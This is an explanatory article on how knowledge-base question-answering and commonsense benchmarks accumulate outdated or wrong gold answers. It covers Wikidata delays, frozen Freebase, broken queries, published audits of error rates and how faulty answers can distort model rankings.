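Elizabeth II died on 8 September 2022, and Charles III became the United Kingdom's head of state at once. Suppose a benchmark asks "Who is the head of state of the United Kingdom?" and someone runs it on a chatbot in 2023. Whether the chatbot gets the point depends on four dates:

- when the world changed
- when Wikidata's editors recorded the change
- when the benchmark's builders copied Wikidata
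- when the model's training data ended

Editors can't record a death before it happens, which leaves twelve possible orders. Only six of them differ in a way that matters here.

| Builders copied Wikidata | Training data ended | Gold answer | Model's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the death | Before the death | Elizabeth II | Elizabeth II | Right, though the answer is false |
| Before the death | After the death | Elizabeth II | Charles III | Wrong, though the answer is true |
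| Between the death and the edit | Before the death | Elizabeth II | Elizabeth II | Right, though the answer is false |
| Between the death and the edit | After the death | Elizabeth II | Charles III | Wrong, though the answer is true |
| After the edit | Before the death | Charles III | Elizabeth II | Wrong, as it should be |
| After the edit | After the death | Charles III | Charles III | Right, as it should be |

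If builders copy a Wikidata entry before a person's death, the gold answer is true at first and later becomes outdated. If they copy it after the death but before someone edits the entry, the answer is already false, and they could have learned this from the news. In both cases, the benchmark rewards a model with old information and penalises one with new information.

Even when the benchmark is up to date, a model that answers "Elizabeth II" may have learned its training text perfectly and lost the point because that text is old. A model whose training data ended a week after the Queen's death might also give the old answer, because nearly all of that data was written before she died. A chatbot that can search the web should answer "Charles III" in every row, and it would lose the point wherever the gold answer is still "Elizabeth II".

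Outdated answers occasionally become correct again. Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022) report in *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* that QAnswer, a system that answers questions from a knowledge base, still named Donald Trump as president of the United States on 11 March 2021, seven weeks after he left office. That answer has been correct again since January 2025, when Trump returned to office.

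### How long Wikidata takes to record a change

Shrinivasan and Razniewski define delay as the time between a fact becoming true and someone adding it to the knowledge base. Wikidata's edit history shows when someone added a fact, but only a start date on the statement shows when it became true, and most statements have none. Among 2,533 Premier League footballers, 99% had at least one dated value for their team. The next most often dated property was the number of matches played, at 3.9%.

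The edit history is also hard to use. Only one of Wikidata's download formats contains all of it, spread over 2,125 compressed files, and a single file can expand to 78 gigabytes. According to *WiDiff*, one earlier dataset of changes was promised but never released, and a service for querying old versions has gone offline. WiDiff now offers the changes as a database, so researchers could calculate the delay for dated statements, but nobody seems to have measured it directly yet.

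Indirect evidence suggests that many facts are added to Wikidata late. Shrinivasan and Razniewski took 50 changes from 2020 for each of four properties of footballers and looked up the reason for each change. Only 9% reflected something that had just happened, while 62% added facts that had been true for some time and 29% were corrections. For players' teams, the property most likely to change, 17% of changes reflected recent events, 47% added older facts and 35% were corrections. A copy of Wikidata therefore lacks many facts that were already true when it was made. But these percentages are shares of edits, so they don't show how long the delays typically are.

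Delays are probably much shorter for heads of state than for footballers' awards. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025) provides some evidence for this from Wikipedia, where editors usually begin updating an article on the day its subject dies. Updates involving a newcomer to public life may take longer, because a statement can't link to a person who has no page. *How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?* (2017) found that 12% of the people and things mentioned in Wikipedia's articles on news events got their own article only after the event did.

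An editor can also leave an update half finished. To record the change of monarch properly, an editor has to add Charles III with a start date, give Elizabeth II an end date, and move the preferred rank from her to him. If the editor adds Charles III at normal rank and leaves Elizabeth II preferred, the full record contains both, but the simplified "truthy" export still contains only Elizabeth II.

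If the end date is missing, a program has to guess whether the statement still holds. Falquet and Aljalbout contrast an undated statement that the Eiffel Tower has three floors, which holds for the tower's whole life, with the Aletsch Glacier's thickness of 900 metres, which holds only for now. *WikiFactDiff* (2024), a dataset made by comparing two copies of Wikidata, treats a missing end date as infinity, so an office-holder whose end date nobody has entered would be recorded as in office indefinitely. Some differences between two copies also don't reflect a change in the world. WikiFactDiff leaves out map coordinates because tiny rounding differences made places look as if they had moved when they had not.

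### Which facts are likely to change

Some properties, such as a person's birthplace, are fixed by definition. Shrinivasan and Razniewski looked for an automatic way to identify properties whose values can change. Their best simple test was whether subjects tend to have several values for a property, since a footballer with six clubs has evidently moved. The number of past edits was nearly useless as a test, because most edits add old facts or correct existing ones.

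They also trained a program to tell whether a fact had changed between 2017 and 2020. On a test where guessing would score about 50%, it scored 83% for footballers' teams but only 64% for clubs' head coaches. Its most useful evidence came from the latest Wikipedia article, in words such as "contract" and "sign". The program therefore mostly detected changes that someone had already written about, and would be less useful for predicting which of today's answers will go out of date.

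### After the copy

A benchmark's release date can make its facts look newer than they are. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, although India overtook it that year. Many of SelfAware's questions come from older datasets, so its answers may have been several years old when it was released.

Checking an old answer against its source is often difficult because Wikidata's ordinary download files stay online for only a few months, according to *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (2024). A researcher can still find an old version of a single page in its edit history, but rerunning thousands of queries on the original data requires a saved copy of the whole file.

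### Freebase, a knowledge base that stopped

Freebase is the extreme case, because nobody can update it. Google's *Announcement* (2014) set 31 March 2015 as the date the service would become read-only. Morris (2015) noticed in *RIP Freebase & data dump question*, a message to the project's mailing list, that some of Google's internal programs seemed to have kept adding facts until mid-July. On 2 May 2016, Douglas announced the end of the programming interface in *So long and thanks for all the data!* (2016) and released a last complete file with technical details of every edit. The final public copy is from 2016, but its facts stop in 2015.

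Google still hosts the files for researchers, but its *Data Dumps* page warns that they "may contain information that is not now (or never was) accurate".

Freebase being frozen does little harm to a system that searches it, because the gold answers come from the same data. It becomes a problem when researchers put the questions to a chatbot that learned from newer text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less*, wrote that Freebase benchmarks still dominated research on knowledge graph question answering eight years after Freebase closed. They also wrote that the answers to most of the questions had changed. This is probably an exaggeration, because they give no count and some questions, such as "what did Boudicca do?", have the same answer as in 2015.

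Xu and colleagues moved one of these benchmarks, WebQuestionsSP, to Wikidata. People had typed its 4,737 questions into Google, and each question came with a Freebase query. A program translated about 60% of the queries using two lists, one matching Freebase entities to Wikidata entities and the other matching relations. One of the researchers converted the rest by hand. Google made the entity list in October 2013 and included only 2.1 million of the safest matches, about 4% of the 50 million topics claimed on Freebase's home page in 2015.

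The researchers dropped 9% of the questions, such as those about countries' trading partners, because Wikidata didn't record the answers. For others, they had to choose between several ways of finding the answer. For example, an author's books appear both under *notable work* on the author's page and under *author* on each book's page. The researchers used the books' pages because the lists of notable works were often missing or incomplete.

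Moving the questions also created new faults. "Who does Ronaldinho play for now in 2011?" contradicts itself when asked after 2011, so the researchers deleted the year. That turned a question with a fixed answer into one about the present, and Ronaldinho has since retired. For "where did Patrick Henry live?", Wikidata had no residence, so the new query returns his place of birth, which may be a true entry but is a poor answer to the question.

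*A Benchmark for Generalizable and Interpretable Temporal Question Answering over Knowledge Bases* (2022) describes a similar problem with copying Freebase's answers directly. The stored answer to "When did Moscow burn?" was the name of the fire of 1812, not a date. Annotators therefore wrote new queries and checked whether each answer was the right type and still current.

### When a stored query stops working

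Rerunning a stored query gives a current answer only if editors still store the fact in the same place. If they move it to another property, the query returns nothing, even though the fact is true and still in Wikidata. If they change a statement's rank, a query for truthy values can return a different answer even though the facts haven't changed.

*CBench* (Orogat, Liu and El-Roby, 2021) collected 17 KGQA benchmarks and found broken queries among them. Some queries for DBpedia returned nothing because its set of classes and relations had changed. A few of the oldest queries no longer ran because the rules of SPARQL had changed. DBpedia also once had two relations, "alliance" and "Alliance", for an airline's membership of a group such as SkyTeam. A benchmark query had to search both, and DBpedia later removed one of them.

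The yearly QALD series of knowledge-graph question answering (KGQA) tests shows how much maintenance such tests need. Of the 408 questions in the ninth edition, 402 had appeared in earlier editions, and 231 of those had a new query. Some of the new queries were probably improvements rather than repairs.

*QALD-9-plus* (2022) reran the DBpedia queries to update the gold answers, and nearly half of the new answer sets were less than 50% similar to the old ones. These differences don't necessarily reflect changes in the world, since a list of films can grow when editors add old films as well as when directors make new ones. Another 51 queries had no equivalent on Wikidata, including the one for "How many calories does a baguette have?"

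Benchmarks that use Wikidata have the same problem. Xu and colleagues ran the 50 test queries of QALD-7 and got no answer from four. The losses are much larger for LC-QuAD 2.0, published in 2019. *Modern Baselines for SPARQL Semantic Parsing* (2022) reports that the original copy of Wikidata was no longer online. On a copy from October 2021, only 4,211 of the 6,046 test queries gave a valid response, and the other 30% were dropped from the test. MARS, the later system described above, kept 4,624 queries on its own copy, so the loss doesn't simply grow with time. The choice of copy and query software probably matters too.

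A researcher whose query returns nothing at least knows that something is wrong. But if the query returns a different answer, the researcher cannot tell from the result whether the world has changed or an editor has corrected or introduced a mistake.

### "When Benchmarks Age"

Jiang and colleagues measured outdated answers in five well-known question sets. They first had a language model pick out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a checkable answer that can change. On 18 and 19 July 2025, another set of programs searched the web for the current answers. The researchers then asked eight models the questions and had a language model judge whether any two answers stated the same fact.

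Their three measures compare the gold answer g, the current answer c from the web and the model's answer a. Each measure is an average over the n time-sensitive questions, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Dataset Drift Score = (1/n) Σ 1(g ≠ c)

Evaluation Misleading Rate = (1/n) Σ 1(a = c and a ≠ g)

Temporal Alignment Gap = (1/n) Σ 1(a = c) − (1/n) Σ 1(a = g)

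The drift score is the share of gold answers that differ from the current answers. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the current answer but is marked wrong, as happens to the model with newer training data in the monarchs example. A positive gap means that the model's answers match the web more often than they match the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Year | Questions | Time-sensitive | Drift score | Misleading rate, lowest to highest model |
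|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 11,313 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 3,270 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 7,830 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 817 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 11–22% |

In 70% of model-benchmark pairs, the model agreed more often with current answers from the web than with the benchmark's gold answers. GPT-4o-mini did so on all five benchmarks. On SelfAware, it matched the current answer 40.2% of the time and the gold answer 25.4%, a gap of 14.9 points. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of −12.4 points on BoolQ, so updating the gold answers would lower its score. Among the Qwen models, larger ones agreed more with current facts.

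BoolQ pairs each yes-or-no question with a Wikipedia passage. When Jiang and colleagues included the passage, seven of the eight models moved towards the old answers. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 4.4 to −14.9 points. They treat this as a sign that old passages mislead models, but BoolQ tests reading, so models are supposed to answer from the passage.

### From time-sensitive questions to the whole benchmark

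The drift scores cover only time-sensitive questions, so "64% outdated" does not mean that 64% of BoolQ is outdated. The share of the whole benchmark is

time-sensitive share × drift score

For TriviaQA this gives 0.022 × 0.371, or 0.8% of all questions. The share is 2.5% for Natural Questions, 3.2% for SelfAware, 7.2% for TruthfulQA and 8.8% for BoolQ. One of the paper's reviewers did this calculation and asked the researchers to be open about how few questions the problem affects in three of the five sets.

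In their reply, Jiang and colleagues called the product misleading and said that it underestimates the bias. For the score on a whole benchmark, the reviewer is right. A model can lose a point in this way only if the gold answer is outdated, so the misleading rate should never exceed the drift score and the effect on the total is smaller still. The paper itself multiplies by the time-sensitive share when it corrects a model's accuracy:

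corrected accuracy = original accuracy + misleading rate × time-sensitive share

The largest correction is 4.5 percentage points (0.231 × 0.196), for GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA. The same model gains 0.4 points on TriviaQA. A second version of the formula replaces the misleading rate with the alignment gap, so it also subtracts the points that models earned with outdated answers. This reduces GPT-4o-mini's correction on TruthfulQA to 3.1 points.

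The reviewers also objected that benchmarks were already well known to age, and they wanted the paper to offer a solution as well as describe the problem. Jiang and colleagues answered that nobody had measured the problem systematically before, and that finding current answers for the 798 time-sensitive items in Natural Questions had cost them only $49.53. Two reviewers also doubted the method, or at least its cost and complexity, and one pointed out that every stage relied on language models, with few human checks.

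Those checks leave room for sizeable errors. Three people examined 105 of the web answers and judged 89.5% of them accurate. If wrong web answers never match the gold answer, they all count as drift. A true drift of d would then give a measured score of d + (1 − d) × 0.105, so the 24.2% for Natural Questions would mean a true drift of about 15%. Going by the reported accuracy scores, the model also misclassified about one in six of the questions it picked out as time-sensitive.

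The BoolQ score of 63.8% is almost certainly too high, because it conflicts with the paper's other results. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. That answer differed from the gold answer on 17.1% of the time-sensitive questions and matched it on the other 60.7%. If the judging was consistent, the gold answers to that 60.7% are still current, so at most 39.3% can be outdated. The results for the other seven models also imply a limit below 63.8%. The judging model may have had difficulty comparing a bare "yes" with a full sentence from the web. With the 39.3% limit, at most 5.4% of BoolQ as a whole is outdated.

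The drift score also counts answers that were wrong from the start. In their reply to the reviewers, Jiang and colleagues cited "Do you have to pay to use the ITV hub", a question about a British television service that BoolQ answers with "yes". They call this answer outdated because people can now watch for free with adverts. But BoolQ's passage describes a separate paid version without adverts, which suggests that the ordinary version was already free.

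The method of calculation carries over to benchmarks built from Wikidata or ConceptNet, but the percentages don't, because none of the five sets comes from either source. A Wikidata benchmark about film directors would have almost no time-sensitive questions, while every present-tense question in one about heads of government would be time-sensitive. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards. Seven have 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and all eight came out between July 2023 and September 2024. Newer models have seen more recent text and know more, so they probably lose more points to the same outdated answers.

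### How ConceptNet ages

ConceptNet has few entries about office-holders to go out of date. Its generalisations age gradually, mostly as technology and word use change. In 1999 a volunteer could correctly have entered that taking a photograph requires film, or that a telephone is usually found on a desk. Neither statement became false on a particular day, so the four dates are hard to apply.

When a word gains a new meaning, its old edges usually stay true but become incomplete. "Tablet" meant a pill or a slab of stone long before it meant a computer. If ConceptNet has no edge for the computer sense, a program that treats missing edges as false could list "computer" as a wrong answer to "What is a tablet?" A word can also become an insult, or stop being one, while the edge that links it to its synonyms stays the same.

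You can't tell the age of a ConceptNet edge from its weight, because nothing lowers the weight when habits change. A statement about telephones that ten people agreed on in 2000 would outweigh a newer one from a single volunteer. The ready-made file dates from 2019, so it can't reflect later changes in habits.

CommonsenseQA is less likely to have outdated answers than a benchmark made directly from edges, because people wrote its questions in 2018 and would have noticed an obviously old-fashioned answer. But its gold answers reflect what those writers considered normal at the time. A model trained on later text may give different answers about where people work or how they pay for things, and could lose points for them.

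## How many published questions have wrong answers?

Published error rates for these benchmarks range from about 2% to 76%, mainly because researchers count different things. The broadest check covered 16 question sets built on knowledge bases. Its annotators accepted only about 56% of the questions, but they apparently rejected some for poor wording, so fewer than 44% have a false gold answer. In CommonsenseQA, people preferred another answer to the gold one for 13% to 22% of questions, depending on the method, but few of its gold answers are plainly false. In MQuAKE, a popular test of model editing, up to a third of the gold answers conflict with edits elsewhere in the test. Very few of the known errors come from a false entry in Wikidata or ConceptNet.

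### A check of 16 question sets

For *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined by hand 1,180 questions from 16 datasets for knowledge-graph question answering (KGQA). They took their largest samples from two Freebase sets, WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP) and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), because nearly 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 had tested systems on one or both.

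Two annotators who knew the field judged each question separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They checked whether the gold answer was true and whether the question was clear and suitable. If the dataset stored a query, they also checked whether the query matched the question.

The margins of error in the table are 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share judged correct and n is the number of questions checked. If the samples were random, the true share should fall within the margin about 95% of the time.

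| Source | Question set | Checked | Judged correct | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata and part of Freebase | KQA Pro | 60 | 67% | ±12 |
| Wikidata | CSQA | 60 | 65% | ±12 |
| Wikidata and DBpedia | QALD-9-plus | 60 | 63% | ±12 |
| Wikidata and DBpedia | LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 | 60 | 38% | ±12 |
| DBpedia | QALD-9 | 60 | 62% | ±12 |
| DBpedia | SimpleDBpediaQA | 60 | 43% | ±13 |
| Freebase | FreeBaseQA | 60 | 99% | unclear |
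| Freebase | CFQ | 60 | 72% | ±11 |
| Freebase | GraphQuestions | 60 | 70% | ±12 |
| Freebase | ComplexQuestions | 60 | 63% | ±12 |
| Freebase | WebQSP | 100 | 52% | ±10 |
| Freebase | CWQ | 300 | 49% | ±6 |
| Freebase | GrailQA | 60 | 30% | ±12 |
| YAGO | Dynamic-KGQA | 60 | 45% | ±13 |
| WikiMovies, a knowledge base about films | MetaQA | 60 | 20% | ±10 |

CSQA here is a set of questions asked in conversation. It has nothing to do with CommonsenseQA, which some papers also shorten to CSQA.

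The margins are too wide to rank KQA Pro against CSQA, or WebQSP against CWQ. LC-QuAD's low result is probably real, because the top of its range is below the bottom of CSQA's. But that row combines two versions of the dataset, so there is no separate figure for LC-QuAD 2.0, the version based on Wikidata. LC-QuAD 2.0 also stores queries without their answers, and the protocol doesn't give the date or the copy of Wikidata that Zhang and colleagues used to get those answers.

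The choice of knowledge base explains little of the variation in accuracy, since the Freebase datasets alone range from 30% to 99% correct. How people made the questions seems to matter more. FreeBaseQA, the most accurate of them, began as trivia questions with answers. Its makers matched these to Freebase and had people check the results, so the answers did not depend on Freebase being right. GPT-4o matched 90% of FreeBaseQA's answers without any knowledge base, which supports the high accuracy figure, because a model would rarely match a false answer by chance.

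### True facts attached to the wrong question

Zhang and colleagues divide the bad answers into incorrect, outdated and incomplete ones. They print six examples of incorrect answers, and in all six the gold answer appears to come from a true fact that doesn't answer the question. These are four of them:

| Question | Gold answer | What the gold answer is |
|---|---|---|
| When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA? | 1984 | The year Jordan first joined |
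| Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis? | 2005 | The year Murray turned professional |
| Who is the daughter of Bill Clinton married to? | Chelsea Clinton | The daughter |
| Which actor in *The Hospital* was born in the same country as Albert Einstein? | George C. Scott | An American, as Einstein later became |

In each case, a person or a program connected the question to the wrong part of the knowledge base. The query about Clinton seems to have stopped one step too early. A language model wrote the question in the last row and may have changed a shared nationality into a shared country of birth. Correcting entries in the knowledge base would not have prevented any of these errors.

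Most of the outdated answers are to questions about the present. For "Who is the president of Peru now?", WebQSP gives Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. FreeBaseQA still lists Karl Lagerfeld, who died in 2019, as creative director of Chanel. In KQA Pro, the answer to a question about which city has a population of 6,690,432 is "Dalian". That may be correct for the year of the count, but the question is faulty because it omits the year.

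Zhang and colleagues rejected only 48% of their WebQSP sample for all reasons combined, so outdated answers are probably a minority in that benchmark. This casts doubt on Xu and colleagues' statement that most answers in Freebase benchmarks had changed.

An accepted answer can be incomplete because the knowledge base lacks an entry or because the question is too broad. GraphQuestions asks which animals support the British coat of arms and accepts the lion but not the unicorn, perhaps because Freebase listed only the lion. Dynamic-KGQA asks for an American actress known for a film in which she also starred, and accepts only Lindsay Lohan. Its questions come from small extracts of YAGO, so a program can easily write a question that fits one person in the extract and hundreds outside it.

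Other questions have no single answer. In "What does George Wilson do for a living?", the name could refer to a character in *The Great Gatsby*, a comic-strip neighbour or one of several athletes. WebQSP lists 94 titles as correct answers to a question asking for "the book" by Charles Darwin.

### How reliable is the 57%?

Zhang and colleagues give the average correctness as 57%, but the rows of their table average 55.9%, or 54.8% if LC-QuAD counts as two datasets. MetaQA scores 20% in the table and 25% in the text. FreeBaseQA's figure of 98.67% can't come from 60 questions, because 59 out of 60 is 98.33%. It would fit 74 out of 75 or 148 out of 150. According to the text, over half of the datasets score below 60%, but only 7 of the 15 rows do. These errors hardly change the overall result, but they suggest nobody checked the table closely.

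Zhang and colleagues may have counted an ambiguous or badly worded question as a failure even if its gold answer was defensible. They call their measure "factual correctness", but they attribute WebQSP's 52% to poor questions as well as inaccurate answers. They can't have rejected every question they disliked, because they describe many FreeBaseQA questions as too easy and still passed nearly all of them. They don't count false answers separately or report how often the two annotators agreed before discussion.

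Some of the verdicts are doubtful. Zhang and colleagues give 1995 as the correct answer to the question about Jordan, but he also returned in 2001. They reject a CWQ question whose answer is Brad Pitt because it refers to a "non-existent book". The book, *Notes from My Travels*, is real and was written by Angelina Jolie, who was married to Pitt. The question's fault is its garbled wording.

They also had a reason to look for faults, since the same paper offers a replacement dataset, which they rated 96.3% correct. The examples are still real. The fairest reading is that about 45% of the sampled questions had something wrong with the question or the answer, and that a smaller, unknown share had a false gold answer.

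### CommonsenseQA: when people prefer another answer

The gold answer to a commonsense question can be poor without being false. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024) measured this in two ways, using 125 questions from CommonsenseQA and 125 from Social IQa, a test about social situations.

For the first measure, five people rated each answer on its own, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and nobody rated two answers to the same question. In 28 of the 125 CommonsenseQA questions (22.4%), an answer other than the gold one had the highest average rating.

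For the second measure, five to ten people saw the whole question and chose the best option. The majority disagreed with the gold answer on about 13% of the CommonsenseQA questions. Judging by the published percentages, the gold answer failed on both measures for only about 8 (7%) of the 115 questions on which Palta and colleagues compare the two measures.

Another answer was rated above the gold answer in 22.4% of questions, but many of these were near-ties. Across all 125 questions, the gold answer averaged 4.23 and the top-rated answer 4.33. The two scores differ only in the 22.4%, so the average gap there was (4.33 − 4.23) / 0.224, or about 0.45 points. With five raters, that is a total of about two points, which one rater could cause by choosing 5 instead of 3.

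But chance does not explain everything. Palta and colleagues read the 28 questions and found a fault in nearly all of them, most often ambiguity or an option that didn't fit the question. They found no obvious fault in the vast majority of 28 others they chose at random. All their raters were in the United States, so people elsewhere might object to different answers.

### Twenty-nine faulty questions

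In *VarBench*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024) list 29 faulty questions among the 1,221 in CommonsenseQA's validation set, which most researchers use because its answers are public. They came across these faults while replacing the answer options to make new versions of the test. The resulting error rate of 2.4% is probably an undercount, because they weren't looking for errors systematically.

Judging by the reasons given, 11 of the 29 questions have another option about as good as the gold answer. For example, in a question about a program that "kept getting errors", the gold answer is "get frustrated" and "get mad" is marked wrong. In three of the 11, the gold answer appears twice among the options, so a model can choose the right word and still be marked wrong. About ten more have garbled wording or faulty grammar, such as "a person with a what" where the writer meant "watch".

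Only a few gold answers are false. For a question about what you need to wear when hiking, the gold answer is "shin splints", a leg injury. Another gold answer gives too much resistance as the cause of a high electric current, but more resistance would lower the current.

Qian and colleagues also object to a question about a self-referential book by someone called Kramer, because they see no connection with the gold answer, "coffee table". The answer is right, because Kramer writes a coffee-table book about coffee tables in the television comedy *Seinfeld*, but the question tests knowledge of the programme.

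Tests of common sense are often criticised for including questions that depend on knowledge people usually get from books or teaching. In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024), Do, Li and colleagues asked three researchers in the field to classify 100 validation questions, and the researchers judged that 27% (±9) were of this kind. This is not an error rate, because such questions can still have the right gold answers. Do, Li and colleagues trace the criticism to Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who surveyed 139 common-sense benchmarks. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), Davis also found noisy labels and narrow coverage.

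### How much of this comes from ConceptNet?

Palta and colleagues found the same rate, 22.4%, in Social IQa as in CommonsenseQA, although Social IQa is drawn from ATOMIC rather than ConceptNet. CommonsenseQA also has five options per question to Social IQa's three, so more options could beat the gold answer by chance. If ConceptNet's errors were a major cause, CommonsenseQA's rate should have been clearly higher.

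Similar faults appear in tests that don't use a knowledge base. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, 2025) found typing errors, misleading prompts and questions with several equally correct options in HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the best continuation of a short text.

Most of the wrong options in CommonsenseQA come from ConceptNet edges about the same concept as the gold answer, so they can also help trace an error. In the hiking question, they include "fatigue" and "physical exertion". ConceptNet therefore probably listed shin splints, correctly, as a possible result of hiking, and the question writer seems to have mistaken the injury for a piece of equipment.

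The problem with the question about electricity comes partly from ConceptNet, which stores the electrical and temporal meanings of "current" under one word. The question's four distractors, "later", "updated", "still" and "now", all relate to the temporal meaning. They are absurd as answers, so a model can easily pick the gold answer, although that answer is false.

One question asks where the newest baseball stadium is, and the gold answer is Phoenix. Qian and colleagues warn that this answer could go out of date. For major-league stadiums, it was already wrong in 2018, when the question was written, because San Francisco, another option, opened its stadium in 2000, two years after Phoenix. An edge that places a baseball stadium in Phoenix would be true. The question writer, who had to make Phoenix the only right answer, added the false detail "newest".

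Accepting only one answer is also a problem, because a question can have several correct ones. In *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, Junias and Pacheco (2026) had GPT-4o-mini suggest new answers to 5,000 CommonsenseQA questions. For all but one question, they ended up with three correct answers and four incorrect ones. For example, a fox that walks from the city into a forest may be looking for its natural habitat, which is the original test's answer, or for shelter from disturbances.

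Such alternatives don't make the original gold answer wrong, because in a multiple-choice question it only has to be the best option listed. They would matter if someone removed the options and marked free answers against the single gold one. The new answers are not fully reliable either. Two people checked 250 of the questions and found that only 73.6% of the labels were right where the task was to find a pair of implausible answers.

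### Conflicting edits in MQuAKE

Tests of model editing can have wrong gold answers even if every source entry is true. *MQuAKE* (2023) tests whether an edited model also changes its answers to related questions. For instance, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. Each question links two to four Wikidata facts. Most researchers use MQuAKE-CF-3K, a set of 3,000 items with invented edits.

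*DeepEdit* (2024) reported that 998 of these 3,000 gold answers are wrong if a model receives all the edits together. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found the same number and explained how the edits conflict. One edit changes the official language of Helsinki to Black Speech, which J. R. R. Tolkien invented. Another question asks who created the official language of the city where the games company Housemarque is based. That city is also Helsinki, but the gold answer is based on the language still being Finnish, and the question's own edit makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish. A model that accepts both edits should answer "Tolkien", but the gold answer is "Shakespeare".

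The number of conflicts depends on how many edits a researcher applies at once.

| Questions edited at once | Edited questions with a conflicting gold answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 265 |
| 2,000 | 619 |
| 3,000 | 998 |

The paper's highest figure, 76%, comes from a different procedure, in which Zhong and colleagues also test unedited questions to see whether the edits have damaged other knowledge. In MQuAKE-T, a companion set of 1,868 questions about real changes, editing 100 questions gives 1,421 others (76% of the set) a wrong gold answer. The equivalent in MQuAKE-CF-3K is 2,013 questions, or 67%. But most earlier papers tested only the edited questions, so these conflicts did not affect their results.

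Another fault does not depend on the number of edits. In 672 of the 3,000 cases (22%), all three wordings of the question leave out part of the chain of facts. For example, one case should ask about the religion of the institution that employs Albert Mohler, an American theologian, but all three wordings ask about Mohler's own religion. Zhong and colleagues found these cases with a program that looked for synonyms of each relation, so it may have wrongly flagged some questions that used a synonym missing from their lists.

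None of these checks involved looking up the Wikidata facts, and at least one fact in the printed examples is doubtful. The chain about Helsinki gives Mikael Agricola as the creator of Finnish, but this sixteenth-century bishop developed the written form of a language that people already spoke. The relation is close to the truth but wrong, like the Wikidata entry that listed a foundry as a sculpture's creator.

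### False entry, outdated entry or faulty conversion?

The published figures allow us to sort the errors only roughly by origin. The table also includes the changes that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* made to its Wikidata questions.

| Evidence | Entry always false | Entry outdated | Fault in making the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 KGQA datasets | One probable case, no count | Several cases, no count | All six examples of "incorrect" answers, no count |
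| 29 CommonsenseQA questions | None identified | None identified | Nearly all |
| MQuAKE-CF-3K | Not checked | Not checked | 998 conflicts and 672 incomplete questions, which may overlap |
| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | At most 55 changes, with outdated, vague and disputed cases included | Included in the 55 | At least 64 changes |

The probable false entry in the first row comes from a KQA Pro question about whether Bristol or "Jerusalem" has the lower elevation. The question identifies Jerusalem by an ISNI, a number that libraries use for authors, performers and organisations. According to Zhang and colleagues, the number belongs to a musician. Musicians have no recorded elevation, so an editor had probably attached the number to the city by mistake.

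Faulty conversion is the most common origin of wrong answers in every row where anyone has identified one. It happens partly because different things can share a name. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, filters for shared names and ambiguous labels removed 89 of the 1,400 questions, which come from Wikidata and other sources.

But the comparison is biased, because a reader can often spot a badly made question without any research, while a false entry looks normal until somebody checks it against another source. The researchers who examined CommonsenseQA and MQuAKE didn't check the original entries. Zhang and colleagues checked the answers but didn't publish how many errors were of each type. Their appendix prints five examples each of incorrect, outdated and incomplete answers, so the examples don't show the proportions either.

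*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes a procedure that would give a better count, using a test made from Wikidata's records of political leaders, company heads and sports coaches. A program first rejects records with missing dates, overlapping terms or several holders at once. Annotators then check 200 of the accepted records, noting for each the type of error and the Wikidata statement or web page that supports their verdict. They may not count an uncertain record as valid.

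## What do bad entries do to scores and rankings?

A wrong gold answer lowers the score of a model that answers correctly and raises the score of a model that gives the same wrong answer. Such errors change a ranking only if some models repeat them more often than others. Researchers have repaired several benchmarks and rescored the same systems. Some scores barely moved and one rose by more than 60 points, but most pairs of systems kept their order.

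### The observed score

Suppose that a share e of a benchmark's questions have a wrong gold answer. A model has an accuracy of a on the other questions, which are sound. On the faulty ones, it gives the same wrong answer as the benchmark at a rate of m. Its score is then

observed accuracy = (1 − e)a + em

The first term is credit for right answers, and the second is credit for repeating the benchmark's mistakes. A model that is always right has a = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 1 − e. If 10% of the gold answers are wrong, it scores 90%, and a model can score higher only by giving false answers. On WebQSP, where Zhang and colleagues accepted 52% of the questions they checked, a perfect model would score 52% if every rejected question had a wrong gold answer, which is unlikely.

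The formula fits ambiguous questions less well, because a model's correct answer may not be the one the benchmark accepts. For these questions, m is the chance that the model picks the reading the builders intended.

### When a worse model ranks higher

Take a benchmark on which 10% of the gold answers are wrong, and two models.

| | Accuracy on sound questions (a) | Rate of repeating wrong gold answers (m) | Observed score |
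|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 5% | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86.0% |
| Model B | 92% | 40% | 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 86.8% |

Model A knows more, but Model B ranks first. To get the general condition, let d be A's lead in accuracy on the sound questions and r the amount by which B's rate of repeating wrong answers exceeds A's. B overtakes A when

er > (1 − e)d

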